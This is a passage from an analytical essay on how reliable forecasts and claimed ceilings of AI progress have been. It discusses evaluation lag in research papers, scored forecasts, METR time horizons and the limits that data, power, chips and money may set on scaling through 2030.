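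Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference on language processing. None of them studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018, though ten papers is a small sample. The choice of model could reverse a conclusion: on one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model with nearly the same interface scored 96 per cent. Bowman agrees that exaggerated claims of success are also a problem, and mentions a 2018 announcement that machine translation had matched people, which he considers severely overstated.

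Larger studies have since found the same delay. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used an AI system to sort 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that tested language models. They used a general index of capability to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, roughly one generation of models, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For this figure, they assumed that most tests took place 180 days before publication, because few papers give the date. Among 746 papers that do, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

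About half the abstracts (52.5 per cent) drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Papers with negative conclusions were no further behind the newest models than papers with positive ones, so critics do not seem to be choosing older models. Even so, the delay makes the literature as a whole too pessimistic about current systems, because newer models can usually do what an older model could and may also succeed where it failed.

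Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications. Of those from 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 97 per cent appeared after the successor's release. Among journal articles that a newer model had overtaken by publication, about 81 per cent were already behind when the journal received them, so faster peer review would not fix the problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the average delay in medicine had reached about a year and a half by mid-2026.

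But age alone does not make a finding wrong. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, points out that a study 500 days old may be authoritative about what happened at the time, while a benchmark 20 days old may mislead if its authors don't report exactly what they tested.

### What a fair sample would take

A historian of these claims could start from a list that already exists. For *LLLMs* (2025), researchers searched 250,000 papers from 2022 to early 2025 and identified 14,648 about the limitations of language models. They have published the annotated abstracts. A fair test could then go like this:

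1. Choose a year, such as 2023, and draw 200 of its papers at random.
2. Write down each paper's exact claim, its scope and its ground before looking up what happened later.
3. Repeat the original test on the newest models, adding fresh questions of the same kind in case the old ones have entered the training data.
4. Repeat it on the original model as well, if that is still available.
5. Count the claims that still hold as censored cases, and report how many tests nobody could repeat.

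With 200 papers, the margin of error on the share of broken claims would be about seven percentage points either way.

The fourth step guards against an improvement that isn't real. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, with its mistakes falling at random. A researcher asks it 1,000 questions and publishes the 200 it got wrong as a test of its weaknesses. If the same model answers those 200 questions again, it will get about 160 right, so its score will rise from zero to about 80 per cent even though the model hasn't changed. Bowman gives a related warning about test sets that people build by searching for a system's mistakes, since the system scores zero on them by design.

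No published study appears to have retested a random sample of such claims. Gringras and Salahshoor come closest, because they selected papers without regard to how the findings turned out. They write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", but they leave rerunning the tests to others.

The available evidence is a set of scattered retests. In the four discussed here in most detail, the failures in planning and in applying exceptions had largely disappeared, but the invented packages and the false memoirs remained. Researchers chose those four for their own reasons, so two out of four can't be treated as a base rate.

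## Scored forecasts of AI progress

Several groups have collected forecasts of AI progress and scored them afterwards. This avoids much of the selection that distorts anecdotes, because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. They can't leave out the forecasts that turned out badly, and they give each forecast the same weight, however well known it is.

A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Someone who gave 90 per cent to an event that happened scores 0.01, and someone who gave it 10 per cent scores 0.81, so a lower score is better.

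A forecaster's score still depends on which questions are included. Suppose a commentator makes ten bold predictions with 99 per cent confidence, all wrong, and 990 trivial ones with the same confidence, all right. The average Brier score is about 0.01, far better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 per cent every time. The scoring date matters too, because some errors show up sooner than others.

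### Todd's scoring

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, had argued in a March 2025 article that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. That August he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel tracks the views of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers every month, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd also covers forecasts from superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), the general public, the heads of AI companies and an older survey of researchers.

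| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
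| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major unsolved maths problem | Median researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters: no | No |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were much too low, although he was more optimistic than most of the panel. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

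The largest error was in mathematics. The 2054 figure is the median date from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its experts were more optimistic, with the median expert giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Each of these famous problems carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, 28 years before the survey's median date. Todd had given such an event a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. Events with a 7 per cent chance happen about one time in fourteen, so this miss alone doesn't show that his probabilities were unreasonable.

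Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score is growing exponentially, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20, but he had treated it more like one from 10 to 12. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

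### Low forecasts fail first

Todd published his scores on 24 October 2026, though several of the questions ran until the end of December. Scoring early makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. Once a model has scored 94 per cent, a forecast of 32 per cent is known to be too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until its deadline. So even if equal numbers of year-end forecasts were too low and too high, a scorer in October could mark only some of the low ones as wrong. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but in October it was still open.

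The bias affects how many misses appear on each side, not their size, and an error of more than 60 percentage points on FrontierMath is still large. But a set of questions that have all reached their deadline gives a fairer measure of forecasters' accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research tasks, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Their forecasts tended to be too low, but by much less than Todd's examples suggest.

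The median forecaster in that survey expected a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd did for the end of 2026. Perhaps that group understood the benchmark better, or the two surveys had different rules about which results count. The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong for 2025.

Todd's ranking of the groups may not hold generally either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Those questions also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so experts could still have been more accurate on the AI questions alone. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that more questions resolve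 in 2030, which will make it possible to measure the same people's accuracy over five to eight years. That is closer to the period that matters for most claims about ceilings.

An older analysis shows how much judgements of forecasters depend on which questions the organisers ask. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a study of AI forecasts from a tournament with cash prizes on the prediction site Metaculus. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The study's author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. If they are right, forecasters would have seemed too cautious in a tournament that asked only about benchmarks and not cautious enough in one that asked only about publications. Similarly, the forecasts in Todd's table were far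 too low on mathematics but correctly predicted little effect on GDP.

### Single forecasters

In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu checks the record of Ed Zitron, a publicist and newsletter writer whom Luu calls the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. Luu had seen a Reddit user's list of Zitron's failed predictions but couldn't tell whether the user had chosen them fairly. So he asked ChatGPT for a list without telling it to favour right or wrong predictions, read or skimmed the original posts, and corrected the list where he thought ChatGPT had misread them. He then removed predictions that were untestable, unresolved or bound to come true.

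Luu concludes that Zitron was "wrong on roughly everything". In November 2024 Zitron called Meta a dying company, but its revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025 and 30 per cent in the first half of 2026. He said that whoever at Google had forecast 500 million users for its Gemini assistant should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million. Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, quotes two more predictions from Luu's list. Zitron thought a $10 billion price for the coding company Cursor was implausible, but it sold for $60 billion. He also expected the AI bubble to pop by the second quarter of 2026.

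At least one of Zitron's predictions claimed a limit. He argued in 2024 that models would never make things up less often than they already did, so their performance would stay at that year's level. Luu replies that programmers could already get better results by having a model run its code and try again until the tests passed. Even if Zitron had been right about the models, people could have gotten around the limit by checking the models' output.

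Luu's exclusions affect the score. The Reddit user had marked Zitron wrong because OpenAI didn't collapse within 12 to 24 months, but Zitron had written that the company would either collapse or raise a lot more money. It raised the money, so he was right. Luu left this prediction out because a company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other. That seems reasonable, since 990 trivial predictions shouldn't make up for ten bad ones, but it removed a correct prediction from the score. ChatGPT's list may also favour predictions that people had already discussed online.

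Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* notes that Luu's list of errors runs to November 2025, after which most of Zitron's predictions were untestable or still open. By then Zitron had written that attaching dates to predictions wasn't very useful, but a forecaster who stops giving dates adds nothing more to his record. Tsai quotes defenders of Zitron who point to claims that are still open, including that AI companies' revenue won't cover their spending commitments.

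A forecaster's accuracy score can depend as much on the scorer as on the forecasts. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 per cent accuracy. According to Luu's *Futurist predictions*, an earlier review, this figure counts 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu scored the same predictions and found 7 per cent correct.

Gary Marcus, another sceptic, has a much better record than Zitron, at least by his own count. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he says 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 came true. For 2026, he predicted that human-level AI wouldn't arrive and that household robots would be mostly demonstrations. A forecast that something very large won't happen within twelve months is usually right, whether or not AI progress has a ceiling. Marcus did worse when he ruled out something that was about to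 happen. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the breakthrough in mathematics in July 2025, and that Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

### Brooks's scorecards

Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel on 1 January 2018, and has graded them every year since. In his labels, "NET 2030" means no earlier than 2030, "BY 2030" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) writes that his predictions have held up well but were "a little too optimistic", although many readers had thought them very pessimistic.

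Of the 20 dates in Brooks's table for robotics and AI, 13 are "no earlier than" dates and five are "by" dates. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early, so it can be correct even if the event never happens. Brooks predicted a laboratory robot that could find its way around almost any American home no earlier than 2026. None had appeared by January 2026, so that prediction can no longer fail. He still treats such delays as a sign that he expected too much, so he judges himself more strictly than his labels require.

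Some of his grades involve judgment. He predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts the arrival of language models in 2023 as a success. But language models are a form of deep learning, as he acknowledges when he says they use the same kind of network with many more layers. He also uses a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened but differ from what companies promised. For example, he predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up points before 2032. Waymo seems to offer one, and his prediction would be wrong if an empty driver's seat were enough to make a taxi driverless, but Brooks doesn't count it because people can intervene remotely.

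In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks settled seven more predictions early. Six were "no earlier than" dates that he judged certain to hold. Two of these concerned robots that physically help elderly people and robots that carry a parcel from a van into a house. He had said neither would be in use before 2028, and he saw no chance of either being in use within the remaining 18 months. For the taxi services, he relaxed his own definition to allow remote operators and still concluded that they wouldn't reach 50 large American cities by the end of 2027. He conceded that the seventh prediction, that suborbital tourist flights would run more than once a week by 2026, was too optimistic. Another 19 predictions remain open, five of them "not in my lifetime".

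Todd and Brooks can therefore both be right. Software reached the milestones forecast for mathematics and programming years early, while robots progressed more slowly than even a forecaster known for caution had predicted.

### Forecasts that were too high

For most of AI's history, the well-known errors overestimated progress. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists these and many others, including I. J. Good's 1965 view that an "ultraintelligent machine" would probably exist before 2000.

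The archive sorts forecasts into "closed (falsified)" and "open", with no category for forecasts that came true. Nick Bostrom's 1998 forecast of superhuman AI by about 2033, for example, would fit neither category if it succeeded. The archive therefore can't be used to estimate a base rate, and neither can a list of broken limits, which has the opposite bias.

The archive also mixes late forecasts with wrong ones. Simon and Allen Newell forecast that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and the archive counts this as false because the number of radiologists has grown. That growth refutes his advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't test whether the software reads scans better than they do.

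Some recent forecasts also overestimated progress. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, recalls that in April 2024 Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Todd's rule for company leaders would stretch Musk's original 20 months to as many as 60, or April 2029, so a forecast that missed its own deadline could go years without being counted as wrong.

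The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes a more careful revision in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought it plausible that by August 2025 models would complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time. They did not, although progress that year was about 50 per cent faster than the historical rate. Greenblatt, who had taken the fastest scenarios seriously, found that he needed to lower his expectations in the same months that Todd found forecasts too low.

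### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Greenblatt used a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times people on a set of tasks and estimates how long a task can take people before a model's success rate drops to 50 or 80 per cent. This "time horizon" has been doubling about every four months.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares such estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI doing research work inside the companies. Ramez Naam calculated a benchmark horizon for each model by converting its score on a general capability index into METR's units. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times the one found inside OpenAI and 41 times the one found inside Google. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, were more than 110 times too long. For the best models in September 2026,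 the benchmark trend implies a horizon of 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

Todd had called *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, citing an estimate that events had moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario. It underestimated revenue, forecasting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario can look slightly too fast, too slow or wildly exaggerated, depending on which of its numbers someone checks.

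Naam's explanation is another form of selection. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark, which favours tidy problems over messy real work. METR has found something similar. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR added tasks that require judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

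Naam lists three objections to his comparison. The index may be a poor way to estimate horizons, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. The last could matter a great deal, because if more than a fifth of a company's tasks are impossible, no model can complete 80 per cent of them.

Errors in METR's measurements explain only a small part of the gap. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but changes the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. If this also holds inside OpenAI, a 12-minute horizon represents nearly the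 same ability as a 30-minute one, and the factor of 33 shrinks to about 13.

The gap also looks smaller when expressed as a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at METR's rate. If real work improves at the same pace as the benchmarks, Naam's gap amounts to a lag of less than two years. The lag will increase if the internal horizon keeps growing more slowly, as he reports for June to October, but four months of data are too few to show whether that will continue.

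### Underestimates and ceilings

Eighteen months of underestimates are good evidence that no ceiling stopped progress on these benchmarks before late 2026. They count directly against the reports of a wall during those months. They are much weaker evidence about later ceilings, because the forecasters were predicting scores on given dates, and such a forecast can be far too low just before progress stops. FrontierMath also can't measure much further progress, because a score of 94 per cent leaves only six points to gain.

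The misses also aren't all independent. Todd says he was too low on several questions because he doubted that one faster trend would last, and it did. He has since adjusted, and if others have too, the next set of forecasts may not lean low at all. Intel's forecasters went from being too low by a factor of six in 1989 to being too high by a factor of about five in 2001.

The record is a reason to expect somewhat faster progress in mathematics and programming over the next year or two than forecasts of slow progress predict. It gives little reason to adjust such forecasts for robots, economic growth or work that requires judgment, where they have done better. A panel could test beliefs about ceilings more directly by estimating the probability that progress on a measure with no maximum score, such as METR's time horizon, will fall below half its current rate by 2030.

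## Weighing a ceiling claimed for AI today

In November 2026 a panel of experts claimed a limit on AI progress, and the claim is still open. The twelve-member panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, wrote the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The study began at Stanford University in 2014 and assesses the field every five years. The panel believes that "the scaling paradigm is running into data and compute constraints", according to the takeaways listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026). Scaling means building models with ever more data and computing power (compute). The panel's reasons, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), are that developers are short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the most advanced models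 costs too much.

### What the panel claims

The claim is about one method. In the same takeaway, the panel adds that the frontier is shifting to reasoning and to the compute a model uses while it answers. According to Constantin, the panel expects future gains to come from better algorithms, more compact models and longer reasoning. In its last takeaway, it expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. Someone who reads only the headline about scaling "running out of road" could easily miss that the panel also names a way around that limit.

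The takeaway gives no figure or date. Models could grow a hundred times larger even if scaling runs into constraints, so the claim is hard to test without numbers from other sources.

The way around the limit also has a weakness. Models that reason for longer can make up for a shortage of data, but they need more compute for every answer, so the price of compute could limit the new method as well as the old one.

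Wooldridge presented the report at Stanford in November. According to the announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), he would discuss why the field's insiders underestimated in 2021 how far scaling would go. As the testimony calculation showed, that kind of underestimate is a reason to check the grounds for the panel's claims, but not to believe the opposite.

### Data, power, chips and money to 2030

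In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It considered power, chip production, data and a "latency wall", a limit on training speed set by unavoidable delays in the computation. According to The Decoder's summary, runs of up to 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, looked technically feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the main obstacles.

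Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) estimates that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will need hundreds of billions of dollars, gigawatts of electricity and 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of publication. (Fourfold annual growth for five years gives a factor of 1,024.) Google DeepMind commissioned the work, according to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, but the conclusions are the researchers' own.

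*大模型竞争进入下半场* (Yao, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that developers will have nearly used up good public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. That limit applies only if they train solely on existing public text. Companies such as Snorkel AI now sell data made to order. For a cancer centre in New York, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patients' records and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model was 93 per cent accurate.

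Epoch AI thinks that synthetic data (text that models write), together with images, sound and video, should make it possible to overcome the shortage. Yao warns that models trained repeatedly on other models' output accumulate errors. Such errors should matter less in mathematics and programming, where a computer can throw out wrong answers, than in work that requires judgment. The panel's point about data may therefore be right for only some kinds of task.

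*Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026) describes a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that access to electricity, rather than chips, may be the bottleneck by 2030. Local opposition makes this more plausible. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Developers can look for sites elsewhere, but that takes time.

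**Chips.** *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will fall towards that rate, because the total cannot outgrow sales indefinitely.

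If the largest training runs grew only as fast as chip sales, growth would slow but not stop, and the runs would be about 100 times larger after five years instead of 1,000 times. To keep up fourfold annual growth, a developer would have to train for longer or take a growing share of the world's new chips, reaching about 6.5 times its present share after four years.

Efficiency makes up part of the difference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do nearly 1.8 times as much work. But Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which is a problem for a method that depends on longer reasoning.

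**Money and time.** Larger investments also take longer to produce compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates:

| What a developer must do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
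| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |

Suppose a company triples its compute with each expansion, but only after seeing what the last one achieved. If results take six months, its compute can grow ninefold a year, but if they take two years, it can grow only about 1.7-fold a year. The company can order before the results are in, but then it risks far more money on a guess.

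Whether compute costs "too much" depends on what buyers earn from it. Epoch AI expected AI companies' revenue, which was tripling each year, to exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026, so revenue is not obviously behind that forecast. The panel, however, finds no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and Constantin quotes its verdict that "AI is not yet paying its way". If investors come to agree, they could stop funding new compute well before electricity supply limits it.

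Falling prices don't settle whether the claimed ceiling is real either. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. But that is the price of matching an older model, and the cost of training the next one keeps rising.

Together, these estimates make it quite likely that growth in training compute will slow before 2030. They give much less reason to expect that growth to stop, and they don't show how capability would change, since it also depends on algorithms.

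### How the reference class drives the answer

Someone who has no detailed estimates might turn to base rates. Suppose a planner wants the probability that a limit will be broken within four years, or by about the end of 2030. If limits fall at a constant rate with a half-life of *H* years, the probability is 1 − 2^(−4/*H*). If they last *m* years on average, it is 1 − e^(−4/*m*). The records in earlier sections give very different answers:

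| Reference class | How long its members last | Chance of a break within four years |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical conjectures before 2020 | Half-life of 117 years | 2% |
| Conjectures, if AI resolved 6% a year | Half-life of 11 to 12 years | 22% |
| Limits of optical lithography | Average of about 6 years | 49% |
| Ceilings on life expectancy | Average of 5 years | 55% |

The planner can arrive at any figure from 2 to 55 per cent without learning anything about data or electricity. Even 2 per cent is too high as a rate for broken limits, because it counts conjectures that mathematicians proved as well as those they refuted.

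The highest figure has a different problem, because the five-year average leaves out the ceilings that were still standing. Suppose ten ceilings fell after an average of five years and two others are still standing after 20 years each. If ceilings break at a constant rate, the best estimate of that rate is the number of breaks divided by the total years of observation, which is 10 / (50 + 40), or one break for every nine years a ceiling stands. The chance that a ceiling breaks within four years then falls from 55 to 36 per cent.

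The assumption that ceilings are broken at a constant rate also matters. Record life expectancy rose so steadily that a ceiling 1.2 years above it would have lasted almost exactly five years. The chance of passing that ceiling within four years was close to zero, even though the average time to pass it was still five years.

None of the four classes fits the panel's whole claim, but some fit parts of it. The data shortage is most like the lithography limits. Engineers derived those limits from a sound formula but treated some of its terms as fixed. Forecasters of a data shortage similarly combine a measured stock of text with an assumption about what models can learn from. But synthetic data has a much shorter record of improvement than chip-makers' lenses and resists had.

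For the cost of compute, a closer precedent is Moore's 1995 warning that finance would control the pace of chip-making. Manufacturers now pay about 30 times as much for a lithography machine as the $12 million that worried him. They kept going, but more slowly, and this is only one case. The power shortage depends mostly on whether people finish power stations and transmission lines on time, so records of delays to such projects would be more useful than any list of broken limits. The mathematical conjectures are the worst match, because the panel's grounds are economic and practical.

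One objection is that anyone can choose a reference class to suit their conclusion. An optimist will pick life expectancy, a sceptic will pick the end of Dennard scaling, and each can give a plausible reason. This problem has no general solution, because every claim belongs to many classes and the only class that fits it perfectly contains just that claim.

Still, a planner can make the choice of class harder to abuse by basing it on the reasons given for the ceiling, before looking up how often claims in that class proved wrong. If several classes remain plausible, the planner can average their rates and state the weights. Putting three-quarters of the weight on lithography and one-quarter on the old conjectures gives a chance of 37 per cent. The weights are a judgment, but readers can substitute their own.

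For this claim, the meaning of "broken" matters even more than the class. The panel itself expects the limit to be broken if that means AI keeps improving by some other method. But if it means that training runs keep growing fourfold a year on new human-written text, the data and chip estimates alone make a break by 2030 look unlikely.

### One route or every constraint

The essayist Gwern Branwen offers a reason to expect limits to be broken that doesn't depend on a base rate. He argues in *Technology Forecasting* that a technology needs only one way to succeed, while "to fail it must fail in all ways". When one design has a difficult step, developers can replace the step, do without it or choose a different design. Critics tend to overlook these options and conclude from the one difficult step that nobody will reach the goal. A critic of the Wright brothers could have correctly proved that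 their machine would never fly like a bird, but it didn't need to fly that way.

Gwern gives no probabilities, but suppose there are five independent routes past the data shortage, each with a 15 per cent chance of working by 2030. The chance that all five fail is 0.85⁵, or 44 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is 56 per cent.

Gwern's examples include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Edison's light bulb, all of which succeeded. They show that parallel attempts can work, but not how often. The first four attempts to correct electron lenses failed, for instance, and so did IBM's costly work on X-ray lithography. Gwern also suggests extrapolating trends by 20 years and calls that span "a minor error of timing", but it is five times as long as the whole period that someone planning for 2030 has to consider.

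Gwern recognises two exceptions. A law of physics may rule out every route, or every version of a technology may depend on the same difficult step. He compares two ways of producing a human genome with chosen traits. One is to breed embryos in the laboratory over many generations, which requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again. Probably only one procedure for this would work. The other is to build the genome chemically, which can be done in many ways. Gwern bets on the chemical approach, although embryo breeding had a considerable head start.

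The opposite argument is that progress may require lifting every constraint. A developer with plenty of chips and no electricity can't train anything. Suppose each of four constraints (data, power, chips and money) has a 70 per cent chance of being loose enough for growth to continue until 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all four are loose enough is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, too, the tightest constraint determines the largest possible training run.

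Both calculations assume independence, which is unrealistic. An investment boom would help every route and loosen several constraints, and a crash would do the reverse. Suppose a boom and a crash are equally likely. In a boom each route has a 25 per cent chance and each constraint a 90 per cent chance, while in a crash the figures are 5 and 50 per cent. The averages are still 15 and 70 per cent, but the results change:

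| | Independent | Shared boom or crash | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five routes works | 56% | 49% | 15% |
| All four constraints are lifted | 24% | 36% | 70% |

Positive correlation therefore weakens the argument from many routes and strengthens the case for getting past every constraint. If the correlation is strong enough, the second probability is higher.

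Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If only one of the five routes could ever work, the chance of a success would rise to 75 per cent. Lifting one constraint can also make another harder to lift. Every additional chip needs electricity, so a larger supply of chips makes a power shortage worse. In the extreme case, four constraints that each have a 70 per cent chance of being lifted could have no chance of all being lifted together.

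The two arguments are compatible, because there may be several routes past each constraint. If each of the four constraints has five independent routes past it, and each route has a 15 per cent chance of working, the chance of lifting all four constraints is 0.56⁴, or about 10 per cent. With ten routes each, it is 42 per cent. Anyone multiplying probabilities has to check whether the figure for each constraint already includes all the routes past it. Gwern accuses critics of cryonics of neglecting this when they multiply 10 per cent chances together and arrive at almost zero.

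Some advances would get past every constraint at once. For example, an algorithm that learns as much from a tenth of the data and compute would relieve shortages of data, power, chips and money. With an independent 30 per cent chance of such an advance, the overall chance of getting past all the constraints would rise from 24 to 47 per cent. However, the current pace of AI progress already includes continuing gains in algorithmic efficiency, so efficiency would have to improve faster than before to make up for slower growth in compute.

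### Whether successive methods add up to steady growth

Lovely describes AI research as a relay race, in which each method levels off but another takes over in time to keep overall growth smooth. Gwern makes the same argument about vacuum tubes, which gave way to transistors. The argument is correct if successors arrive often enough and bring large enough gains.

Suppose each method raises capability tenfold before it levels off, and a new one arrives every two years. Capability then grows about 3.2-fold a year. If the gap between methods doubles to four years, growth falls to about 1.8-fold a year, even though every method still has a successor. Exponential growth also requires each method to add more than the last. If one method takes capability from 10 to 100, it adds 90 units, and the next has to add 900. If each method added the same amount, capability would grow linearly.

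Life expectancy is a useful test because it also rose through a series of different advances. New advances did follow the earlier ones, but the pace of the gains changed with each.

The best evidence in AI that one method of progress can successfully take over from another is the change to longer reasoning. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) thinks that giving models more compute while they work on a problem has probably sped up general progress. He distinguishes an older form, in which extra compute helps only up to the most a model used per task in training, from a newer one, in which it keeps helping far beyond that. He expects better management of long contexts and teams of models to extend the newer form further. The series of successors to plain scaling is still short, with one clear case and perhaps the start of another.

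Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that keeping up the pace of AI progress takes exponentially more resources, because new ideas get harder to find. Some researchers hope that AI will solve this by improving itself, but Naam calculates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is now just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. If he is right about resources, shortages of chips and power could slow the search for the next method as well as progress with the current one, because that search also requires compute.

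The history of steam, which Brooks uses as a warning, supports part of Lovely's argument. Steam power advanced through a series of designs, and when petrol engines took over after nearly two centuries, engines as a whole kept improving. Steam turbines still generate electricity from coal, gas and nuclear fission, and Brooks expects them to do the same with fusion.

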